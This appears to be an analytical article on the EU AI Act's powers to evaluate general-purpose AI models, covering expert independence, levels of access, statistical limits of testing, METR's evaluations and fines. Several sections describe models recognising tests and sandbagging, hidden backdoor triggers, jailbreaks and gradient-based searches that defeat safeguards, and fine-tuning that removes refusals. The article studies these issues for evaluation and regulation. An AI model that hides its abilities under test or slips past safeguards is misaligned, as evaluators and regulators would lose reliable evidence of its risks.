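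To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation, and any earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission. The last factor may be a response to CCIA Europe's fear that one expert could evaluate several competitors and carry secrets between them.

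The Commission must consider these facts, but none automatically excludes an expert. An expert who worked under contract for Google ten months ago could still test a model from OpenAI, or even from Google, if the Commission considered the expert independent.

Other EU agencies are stricter about experts' conflicts of interest. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency does not accept experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare their interests over five years. Uuk did not want to copy these rules straight away, because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model and many of those people work for the companies that build such models. Under the institute's proposal, past ties to a provider would not have counted against an expert until 2 August 2028. After that date, a conflict of interest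 from the preceding 12 months would have excluded an expert automatically. The Commission chose a single flexible rule instead of a phased one, which leaves more to its judgement in each case.

The Commission accepted the institute's request for declarations of interest, which the draft had not required. Every appointed expert must now make one, using the same form as the scientific panel. The institute also wanted the Commission to publish the declarations, but Article 3 does not require this. Article 3 also does not stop experts from joining a provider as soon as an evaluation ends. Uuk had proposed a 12-month ban so that experts would not be tempted to write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

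Under Article 3(5), a provider can now object to an appointed expert by submitting reasoned observations that the expert does not meet the criteria in the Act. CCIA Europe had asked for this, arguing that a company may know things the Commission does not, such as an expert's ties to a competitor or a past lawsuit. The provider can object only after the appointment, and the article does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

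The Commission may end an appointment on any of three grounds:

- A material change in circumstances has put the expert's independence in serious doubt.
- The expert has failed to keep adequate measures to protect confidential information.
- A provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The standard of proof in the third ground is very high, so a company with good but incomplete evidence would probably fail. The Commission also keeps its discretion in all three cases, whereas the institute wanted a duty to remove a compromised expert. The third ground mistakenly refers to observations under Article 3(4), although the right to make them is in Article 3(5). The error should have no effect, because Article 3(4) has nothing to do with observations.

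The Actuarial Association of Europe found that the draft had detailed rules on independence but no criteria for technical competence. It wanted evaluation teams to include people with strong statistical skills. The adopted text leaves such criteria to the individual calls.

### Requests the Commission left out

The Future of Life Institute supported the broad list of access types, but the final text omits three of the institute's requests on how evaluations should work.

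Most importantly, Uuk asked the Commission to state that it can demand access to a model both with and without its safeguards. Before release, a company usually trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters around it. Evaluators who see only the finished product learn how well these safeguards work on the day of the test, but they may not learn what the model could do if someone got past them.

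The Regulation does not mention unprotected versions of models, but the Commission has good arguments that it can demand access to them. Some employees normally have access to the unprotected version, so employee-level access should include it. A filter that blocks the evaluators' questions could also count as a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation. And under the Commission's guidelines, the protected and unprotected versions count as the same model. A company might reply that it never placed the unprotected version on the market, and an explicit rule would have settled the matter.

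The institute also asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, with more time for systemic-risk models and whenever the experts say they need it. It argued that the thoroughness of an evaluation depends closely on how long evaluators have access, and that testing has become harder because models may behave differently when they detect a test. The adopted text doesn't commit the Commission to a minimum period, but the Commission can give its evaluators as long as it likes by writing the period into the conditions of access.

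The third request was that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed. The Commission did not accept this request. It could still choose to publish summaries, but if it does not, the public and the European Parliament may never learn what it found.

Other requests from the companies failed. BSA wanted a compulsory structured dialogue before every access decision, so that the AI Office could first check whether it could answer its questions from the company's existing documents. The dialogue remains optional, as it is in the AI Act.

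### Whether the list goes beyond the AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act mentions source code but not weights or hosting infrastructure. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself powers that the Parliament and the Council never granted.

The EU treaties let the Commission make two kinds of rules under a law. In a delegated act, it can supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts, while in an implementing act it can only add detail so that the law applies in the same way everywhere. Article 92(6) provides for an implementing act on "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", so the list is lawful only if it adds detail to Article 92(3) without extending it. The line between supplementing a law and adding detail to it is not sharp. Buchanan, of the European Chemicals Agency, commented on an earlier judgment that the Commission seems to have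 more freedom with delegated acts, but that this impression "may be misleading".

The Court of Justice has tended to interpret implementing powers generously. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Parliament challenged a Commission decision on EURES, a European network of employment services, arguing among other things that the Commission had opened the network to private companies although the underlying law referred only to public bodies. The Court dismissed the case. In 2023 it also upheld an implementing rule on value added tax that treats an online platform as the seller if it sets the essential terms of a sale. Fenix, the company behind OnlyFans, had been paying tax only on its 20% commission, but under the rule it faced tax on everything fans paid. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Court found the Council had not exceeded its authority.

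The Commission has a strong legal basis for demanding access to a model's weights. Article 92(3) gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a trained model consists mainly of its weights. The article's wording is also open-ended, since the word "including" makes source code only an example. The best counterargument is that the Parliament and the Council mentioned weights in Article 53's exemption for open-source models but not here, though that omission is weak evidence given how broad the wording of Article 92(3) is.

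CCIA Europe argued for a narrower reading in which API access comes first and the Commission may use "further" means only as a last resort. Article 92(3) joins the two with "or" and sets no order. The Commission may still have to start with an API in many cases, because proportionality requires the less intrusive method when it would work equally well.

It is less certain that the Commission can order access to the infrastructure hosting a model. BSA argues, with some force, that Article 92(3) covers access to the model and not to other companies' machines. The Commission can reply that the infrastructure is one of the "technical means" in the Act because evaluators often need it to reach the model. That reply works if evaluators log in to a server to test the model, but less well if they want to inspect the server itself, for example to see how well the company guards against theft. For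 that, the Commission might have to rely on an information request.

The power over logging is the most open to challenge. Article 92 does not mention logs, as BSA pointed out. The Commission could defend the power as one of the "conditions for the evaluations" that it must set under Article 92(6). But an implementing act cannot override the Act itself, so a provider of a systemic-risk model could refuse an order that would force it to neglect its security duties under Article 55.

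No court has ruled on any of this. A company could raise these arguments in a challenge to an access decision, but the decision would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Even if the court struck down the list, the Commission could issue a new order for the weights under Article 92(3) alone, because the list only gives examples of what that provision allows. To keep the weights closed, the company would have to persuade the court that the AI Act itself does not let the Commission demand them.

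## What each depth of access can show about a model

A court deciding whether an access decision is proportionate will want to know what the Commission could learn from a model's internals that it could not learn through an API. The answer depends on what the evaluators are trying to establish. One successful test is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it can't is much harder at any depth of access.

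Evaluators commonly distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access they see all of them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what an evaluator receives at each depth.

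### Black-box access

Every paying customer has a form of black-box access, but an evaluator can get a good deal more without looking inside the model. Charnock and colleagues include:

- the model before its release, and copies saved at various points during training;
- a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests;
- the raw chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer;
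- the ability to switch off the filters around the model.

Suppose a model gives no useful answer to a question about attacking a power grid. It may lack the knowledge to answer, it may have the knowledge but refuse, or a filter may have blocked the reply. A customer often can't tell which happened. If the helpful-only version also fails with the filters off, a lack of knowledge becomes the more likely explanation. The chain of thought may show that the model reached the answer and then left it out of its reply.

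Black-box tests provide the strongest evidence when the model succeeds at the task. If a model breaks into a test network while the evaluators watch, it can break into networks of that kind, regardless of what its developer has documented. A failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more time. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation", and Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box results depend heavily on how well evaluators do it.

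A single prompt that gets around a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) proves that they can fail. Running the same tests with the filters on and off shows how much of the protection comes from the filters.

Black-box access helps check compliance only where a company has made a claim about behaviour, for example that its model refuses to write malware. Evaluators can test that claim directly, but they can learn very little this way about where the training data came from or how well the company guards the weights.

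A result also applies only to the version that the evaluators tested. The US and British governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and warned that an updated version might produce different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They called their results a partial assessment and told readers not to treat them as a sign that the model was safe to release.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

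Suppose evaluators send a model 3,000 requests drawn at random from a large collection of dangerous requests, and it gives no dangerous answers. Let p be the model's failure rate, the chance that a request drawn from this collection gets a dangerous answer. The chance that one request gets a safe answer is then 1 − p, and the chance that n independent requests all do is (1 − p)^n.

The evaluators want the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with their clean result. For 95% confidence, they set the chance of a clean result at 5%:

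(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than about 0.1%, the evaluators would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 requests. This threshold comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of requests.

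The 0.1% is a ceiling, and the true rate could be zero. But evaluators cannot use this test to tell a perfect model from one that fails once in 2,000 requests, because the second would still pass about 22% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, a million dangerous requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the ceiling to one in a million, the evaluators would need three million clean answers, which would take about five weeks at one request per second. If one of the 3,000 answers were dangerous, the ceiling would rise to about 0.16%.

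The ceiling also applies to a single request. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

More seriously, the calculation covers only requests like those in the collection. If the collection is in English, the result does not show how the model answers in Hungarian. Attackers look for inputs that the evaluators did not think of, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps. A model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, increasing the number of ordinary requests from 3,000 to three million will not reveal the backdoor.

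The calculation fails altogether if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Sending more requests of the same kind then gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test, but does not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests often differ from real use in ways a capable model can detect, such as an artificial setting or an overly neat task. The model may then behave more carefully than it would with a customer. It may also deliberately perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. Evaluators can respond by making the tests more realistic, comparing the results with records of real use, reading the chain of thought, or examining the model's internal state.

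METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, acknowledged this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. In its report, which Uuk quotes, METR described the set-up as "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and said it had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR also said it had worked quickly and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort could have produced higher scores, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what o3 could do. METR added that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

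Uuk cites this evaluation to support the Commission's power to demand weights and hosting infrastructure, but it better supports a demand for less intrusive access. Uuk thinks nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. If that means the chain of thought, the company can supply it through an API.

METR's tests of Chinese models also show that access to a model's weights helps evaluators only if they have the methods, computing power and time to use them. METR repeated its warning about sandbagging when it evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, even though anyone can download the weights of models such as DeepSeek-R1. It ran at least one of the Qwen models through an unreliable API, which limited the test.

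### Grey-box access

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. An API usually returns only the token the model picked. Evaluators with grey-box access can also see the probabilities, so they can work out how likely a rare answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

For example, suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts and refuses the rest. Evaluators who send that request 3,000 times have a 74% chance of never seeing it comply. If compliance and refusal begin with different words, evaluators who can see the probability of each possible first word could find the 0.01% chance of compliance in a single attempt. The method works less well when the model first writes a long chain of thought, because the probabilities then depend on what it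 has written, so evaluators have to sample many chains. The result also applies only to the request they tried.

Grey-box access can include fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of new examples. Evaluators can use it to test how easily they can remove the model's refusals and what the model can do without them. Charnock and colleagues think this gives a more reliable upper limit on a model's capabilities than prompting does. Such testing matters most for models that outsiders can modify, either because the weights are public or the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, so evaluators have to check that any ability they find goes beyond the examples they supplied.

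Evaluators may also see how the filters responded to each request, which lets them tell whether the model refused the request or a filter blocked it. A filter's score may also show how close the request came to getting through. If the model would have complied nearly every time without the filters, the product's safety depends on them, and the evidence doesn't support a company's claim that the model itself is safe.

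Companies have reason to be careful with this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use the probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, including its size.

### White-box access

At this depth, evaluators can read and change the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. They can also fine-tune it towards any goal and examine the filters separately from the model. They can do this through a special API or on the company's premises, without their own copy of the weights.

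Evaluators with white-box access also get gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or an internal number changed slightly. They can use gradients to search for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, changing the input step by step in whichever direction makes a dangerous answer more likely. Evaluators with black-box access have to guess which prompt might work.

Evaluators with access to a model's activations can build a probe, a small statistical model trained to detect something specific, such as whether the larger model is treating a situation as a test. They can then suppress the pattern the probe finds and repeat the task. If the larger model does much better at writing cyberattacks the second time, they have evidence of sandbagging that would be very hard to get from ordinary queries.

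Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviours that input-output testing had missed. That evidence comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Most of the leading American models are closed, so the value of such access for them is inferred from other models. The inference is reasonable because the models work in broadly similar ways, but a method may not work as well on a much larger model.

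Even white-box access does not let evaluators prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A probe may miss signs of deception because it is poorly designed, and a search for jailbreaks may stop before it finds one. The weights also do not show who can copy them or what the company did after an incident.

This affects how the Commission can justify an order. If API tests reveal a dangerous ability, the Commission may not need the weights to prove that it exists. API tests prove least when they find nothing, so a clean result can strengthen the case for deeper access, provided the Commission has some other reason to suspect a risk. The company will argue that the same result settles the matter.

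### Source code without the weights

Source code is the only component that Article 92 names, perhaps because regulators are used to ordinary software. Programmers write the rules that an ordinary program follows, so an expert can often predict its behaviour by reading the code.

The code that runs a language model mostly describes a sequence of calculations, such as multiplying the input by one set of weights and passing the result to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random and the code produces gibberish. Training changes only the weights, but the same code may then produce a working computer program or a plan for a cyberattack. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about what a model can do by reading its code, and two companies could run almost identical code and have very different models. An order for source code would not automatically include the weights, which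 the European Commission lists separately.

Source code is much better evidence of what the company did:

- The training code shows what the company rewarded the model for. It may reveal, for example, that the company trained the model on the same tests it later used to show that the model was safe.
- The data-handling code shows how the company collected and filtered its training material, and whether its software was built to skip websites whose owners had refused permission.
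- The code for the safeguards shows what the filters look for, how certain they must be before they block a reply, and whether some customers can turn them off.
- The logging code shows which events the company records and which of them alert its staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, this could have helped to explain why OpenAI's monitoring missed the models' message board.

Most of this bears on compliance, so source code is more useful for an evaluation through gateway (a) than for finding out what a model can do. Code shows what a program would do if run, but to establish what the company actually ran, evaluators also need the settings, training records and logs. They need the datasets themselves to find out what was in them.

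### The access that outside evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators usually get black-box access, limited information about the model and days rather than weeks to test it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The assurance is of some use, but METR could not check it without seeing those results.

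With one to three weeks, evaluators can find the obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new tests or to repeat the ones that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information and time as parts of access, alongside the model itself, and combine the three into levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
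| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, chains of thought and filters that can be switched off | System prompt, broad outline of training data, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and filter responses | Adds the methods behind the company's own tests and the settings of the deployed product | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capabilities |
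| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and free choice of training goal | Adds full internal test reports, detailed make-up of the training data and rules on employee access | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

They argue that companies could offer AL2 now, because existing safeguards such as confidentiality agreements and controlled APIs can handle most of the security risk. They also warn against substituting one part of access for another. Complete documentation of the training data will not reveal most backdoors, and extensive documents don't help evaluators much if they have no time to read them. But token probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they let evaluators reach the same precision with fewer samples.

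Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published research, companies' reports and discussions with experts. They did not give several teams different access to the same model and compare the teams' findings, so their work supports the order of the levels better than any estimate of how much more an evaluator would find at AL3 than at AL1.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Some of the clearest cases from 2026 where deeper access changed a conclusion involved documents and interviews. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a survey about the model's use was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. An evaluator with full access to the model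 but none to the company's reasoning would not have noticed this.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also received a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording gave readers little reason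 to suspect that the case was so close.

METR reached this view during a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks from August to October, METR examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

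METR spent nearly three months inside Anthropic, but its findings still allowed very different conclusions about the size of the effect. Lorica notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

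Readers of the study saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could state its main conclusions freely, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public was missing.

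An evaluation under Article 92 would put the Commission in METR's position. The public would be in the position of METR's readers, or a worse one, because the Commission does not have to publish anything. Unlike METR, which depended on Anthropic's consent for everything it saw, the Commission can list what it wants and fine a company that refuses.

Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission request the same level of access. Anthropic would now find it hard to argue that such access is unworkable, though it could still object that it chose METR and agreed the terms itself.

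### What signatories have already promised

Companies that have signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model before its release, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been assessed or was on the market before the Code. It is also exempt if it looked early and properly for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any.

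The company must give these evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and engineering support. The Code mentions activations, gradients, raw output scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. This includes white-box access, but the Code requires it only "as appropriate" and doesn't define when that is. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as making AL1 the minimum and AL2 the current state of the art, with AL3 beyond both, but they acknowledge that other readings are possible.

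After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its least protected counterpart and the chains of thought of both. This duty, too, has an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators for what they find or publish, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

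For tests before release, signatories also promise not to undermine an evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. That weakens their objections to the Commission's power over logs, at least for logs that record the content of a test. But the Code doesn't forbid logs that record only who connected and when.

The AI Office receives much of the resulting evidence. Signatories must send it any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and describe what access those evaluators had. A signatory that used no outside evaluators must explain why an exception applied. Signatories must also supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. If outside evaluators found nothing after a week of black-box access, the office can see that this is weak evidence and ask for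 the access they lacked.

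## How the powers bind companies outside the EU, and the penalties for refusal

Under Article 2 of the AI Act, a provider's duties depend on where it offers its model, so the Act can bind a California company that has no office, server or employee in the EU. The Act applies if the company, as part of its business, lets a firm in Lisbon use the model through an API.

The Act covers a foreign company whose AI system produces output that people use in the EU, but it has no such rule for models. If a consultancy in Chicago uses an AI system to write a report for a client in Paris, the consultancy may have duties under the Act, but the report does not put the underlying model on the EU market.

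A model can also enter the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a US developer supplies its model only to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the model is then on the EU market and the US developer is its provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it does so, the Canadian company becomes the provider, and the Commission would have to send any access decision to that company. The Canadian company may never have held the weights, and could give access to little more than its app and its own connection to the model.

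### What a representative in the EU can deliver

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. Providers of open-source models are exempt, unless their models pose systemic risk. According to the guide *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the representative checks that the provider has prepared its documentation and met its duties, keeps copies of the documentation for ten years, gives the AI Office information on request and helps with investigations. Under *Article 54*, the office can also address the representative instead of the provider.

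The Commission therefore has an EU address for its letters and a representative that must answer questions about documents. But the representative doesn't control the model. It can be a specialist firm such as Prighter, where Mätzler is a partner, that cannot access its client's servers.

Under Article 92(5) of the EU AI Act, either the provider or its representative may supply information, but access must come from the people who represent the company by law or under its statutes, normally its directors. They can instruct the company's engineers to provide access without moving the weights out of the United States, for example by opening a remote connection.

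If a company refuses access, the Commission cannot send officials into a US data centre, because a public authority needs another country's consent to enforce its orders there. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't provide for surprise inspections inside the EU either, so the Commission depends on the company wanting to avoid the penalties.

A provider that refuses could also lose its representative. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Commission could then order the provider to appoint a new representative, and fine the provider if it doesn't. The representative faces no fine under Article 101, which covers only providers.

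### Models that are not on general sale

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reported in August, because the Commission's new powers let it evaluate models before release. The Act supports that only in part. Much depends on what the company has done with the model so far:

| Situation | Can the Commission order access? |
|---|---|
| Unreleased version of a model already on the EU market | Yes, on the Commission's reading of "model" |
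| Entirely new model, still in development | Probably not |
| Systemic-risk model used only inside the company, including by staff in the EU | Arguably yes |
| Systemic-risk model used only inside the company, by staff outside the EU | Probably not, unless a product sold in the EU depends on it |
| Model supplied to a few selected partners, at least one in the EU | Yes, if the supply is commercial |
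| Model clearly withheld from the EU | Not from its developer |

**Models still in development.** Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, reinforcing a similar exception in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. But some of the Act's duties begin during development. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2025), a set of questions and answers, lists three: notifying the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold, documenting its training and testing, and assessing systemic risks from its development.

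The Commission could argue that these duties would be pointless if it had to wait for a release before checking compliance. A company could answer that a duty to notify the Commission of a model does not give the Commission the power to test it. For an entirely new model, the company has the stronger argument, because the exclusion is explicit and the power would only be implied.

An unreleased version of an existing model is different, because the Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as the same model. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies that have not signed the Code of Practice to expect access requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle". If a company sells one version in the EU and is testing a stronger one, the Commission would therefore consider itself entitled to evaluate the stronger one too. Stan's report is right about such versions if the courts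 accept this reading. If they don't, the Commission has to rely on the provider to cooperate before release, as the guidelines encourage.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that lets a few hundred people in Germany try a model for a month before launch could not safely treat the trial as excluded development.

**Models used only inside the company.** Companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its release. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use, and sets out an argument that it does:

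1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union".
2. To get much work out of a model, a company has to build it into a system, for example a coding agent with access to the company's programs and computers.
3. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

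The main objection is that Article 2 mentions putting systems into service but not putting models into service. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot override one. Recital 97 also exempts models used for "purely internal processes", if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The recital's next sentence limits that exemption by requiring systemic-risk models to "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

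The Commission read that sentence literally in its March 2025 questions and answers, exempting internal use only if the model poses no systemic risk. It was more cautious in its July 2025 guidelines, which count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens European customers' conversations for misuse would therefore be covered. It is less clear whether a model that only helps engineers write code would be, because the guidelines' examples do not include systemic-risk models used for other internal work.

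Where an internal model is used matters more than Recital 97 suggests. Pistillo's first step requires use in the Union. The Commission has a reasonable case if a company gives its engineers in Dublin access to the model. If only staff in San Francisco can use it, there is no link to the EU unless the model supports something the company sells there. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models used only internally are out of scope. This is sound advice, but it doesn't give companies a clear rule.

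A company might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". The exemption matters because one of the main internal uses of the best models is to help build their successors. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, because the Act elsewhere distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law similarly treats work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, as scientific research, and scaling up production as product research. By that comparison, using a model to help build the company's next commercial model is product research. However, EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, so the company could argue that the exemption applies.

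The Act sets no minimum number of customers for a model to count as placed on the EU market. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, which under the guidelines includes copying it onto a single customer's own machines. A company that gives a model to twelve selected partners, one of them a bank in Frankfurt, has therefore placed it on the EU market. If a company gives a model to a European university only for safety testing, it could argue that the supply was not commercial.

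**Models withheld from the EU.** A developer that keeps a model out of the EU altogether, including out of other companies' products for the EU, has not placed it on the market, so the AI Act gives the Commission no power to demand access to it. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but this concerns which duties apply to models within the Act's reach. A withheld model may still pose a risk to the EU, since a model in the United States can attack a computer in Europe whether or not Europeans can buy it.

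### The fine for refusing access

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to make available to the Commission access to the general-purpose AI model". The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, disobeys an order under Article 93 or breaks its other duties under the Act.

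Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing access or information, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The error may come from Article 99, which sets those figures for giving false information to national authorities.

For a large company, the percentage determines the maximum fine. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The mistaken 1% rate would put the maximum at a little over €3 billion.

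For a small developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the fixed amount of €15 million applies instead. That is 15% of its turnover. The two amounts are equal when

0.03 × turnover = €15 million

which gives a turnover of €500 million. The fixed amount therefore matters only to companies below that level. It is also not a minimum fine, because the Commission can fine any company less. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate.

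Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" but does not define whose sales count. If Google is the provider, it might argue that the Commission should leave out the turnover of Alphabet's other businesses. In competition cases the EU courts normally look at the whole corporate group, and the Commission would probably ask them to do the same here.

The Commission appears unable to fine a company for each day it refuses to comply, as it can in competition cases. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, and the Commission's Implementing Regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits, but neither text gives the Commission a power to impose them. Without daily penalties, a rich company could accept one fine and keep refusing access. The Commission could take the length of the refusal into account when setting that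 fine, or issue a new access decision and fine a second refusal.

The Commission should be able to collect fines from companies with subsidiaries, bank accounts or customers' payments in the EU, where national courts enforce them. Collecting from a company with no assets there would be much harder, because US courts don't normally enforce foreign governments' penalties.

The requirement of intent or negligence could matter if another government forbids a company from giving access. A company that could not comply without breaking a US export order, such as the one from June 2026, would argue that it was not at fault.

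### Restricting or withdrawing the model

Exclusion from the EU market is the stronger threat for a company that earns a lot there, and the Commission can impose it without help from US courts. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate".

A company can block an order to reduce a systemic risk by refusing access, because such an order requires an evaluation first. The article does not attach that condition to restriction or withdrawal, so the Commission could try to take a model off the market without having examined it, on the ground that nobody outside the company can establish whether it is safe. The Commission would still have to convince a court that the step was proportionate. A refusal alone is very weak evidence of risk, so it would also need other evidence, such as an incident or a warning from the scientific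 panel.

Interim measures under Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation are the fastest way to keep a model off the market. They require an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A refusal could count as the infringement, because Article 92(5) obliges providers to give access, but it could not establish the urgent risk.

Doubts about the legal basis of these measures arise from the two articles under which the European Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation. Article 92(6) covers the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) covers the arrangements and safeguards for fining proceedings. A temporary sales ban does not fit well under either. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and Article 5(3) only sets out how to do so quickly.

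Article 5(3) also has gaps. It allows interim measures "before opening proceedings" for a fine, but doesn't mention such measures after proceedings open and sets no limit on how long they last. A company facing an open-ended ban would have good grounds to challenge it.

### The company's right to be heard

Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, though the company can ask for more time. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count toward the limit.

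After the company receives the findings, it can see the documents they mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not pass the secret parts on to the company. The Commission can withhold a document even from them in exceptional cases, and it does not disclose its own internal papers.

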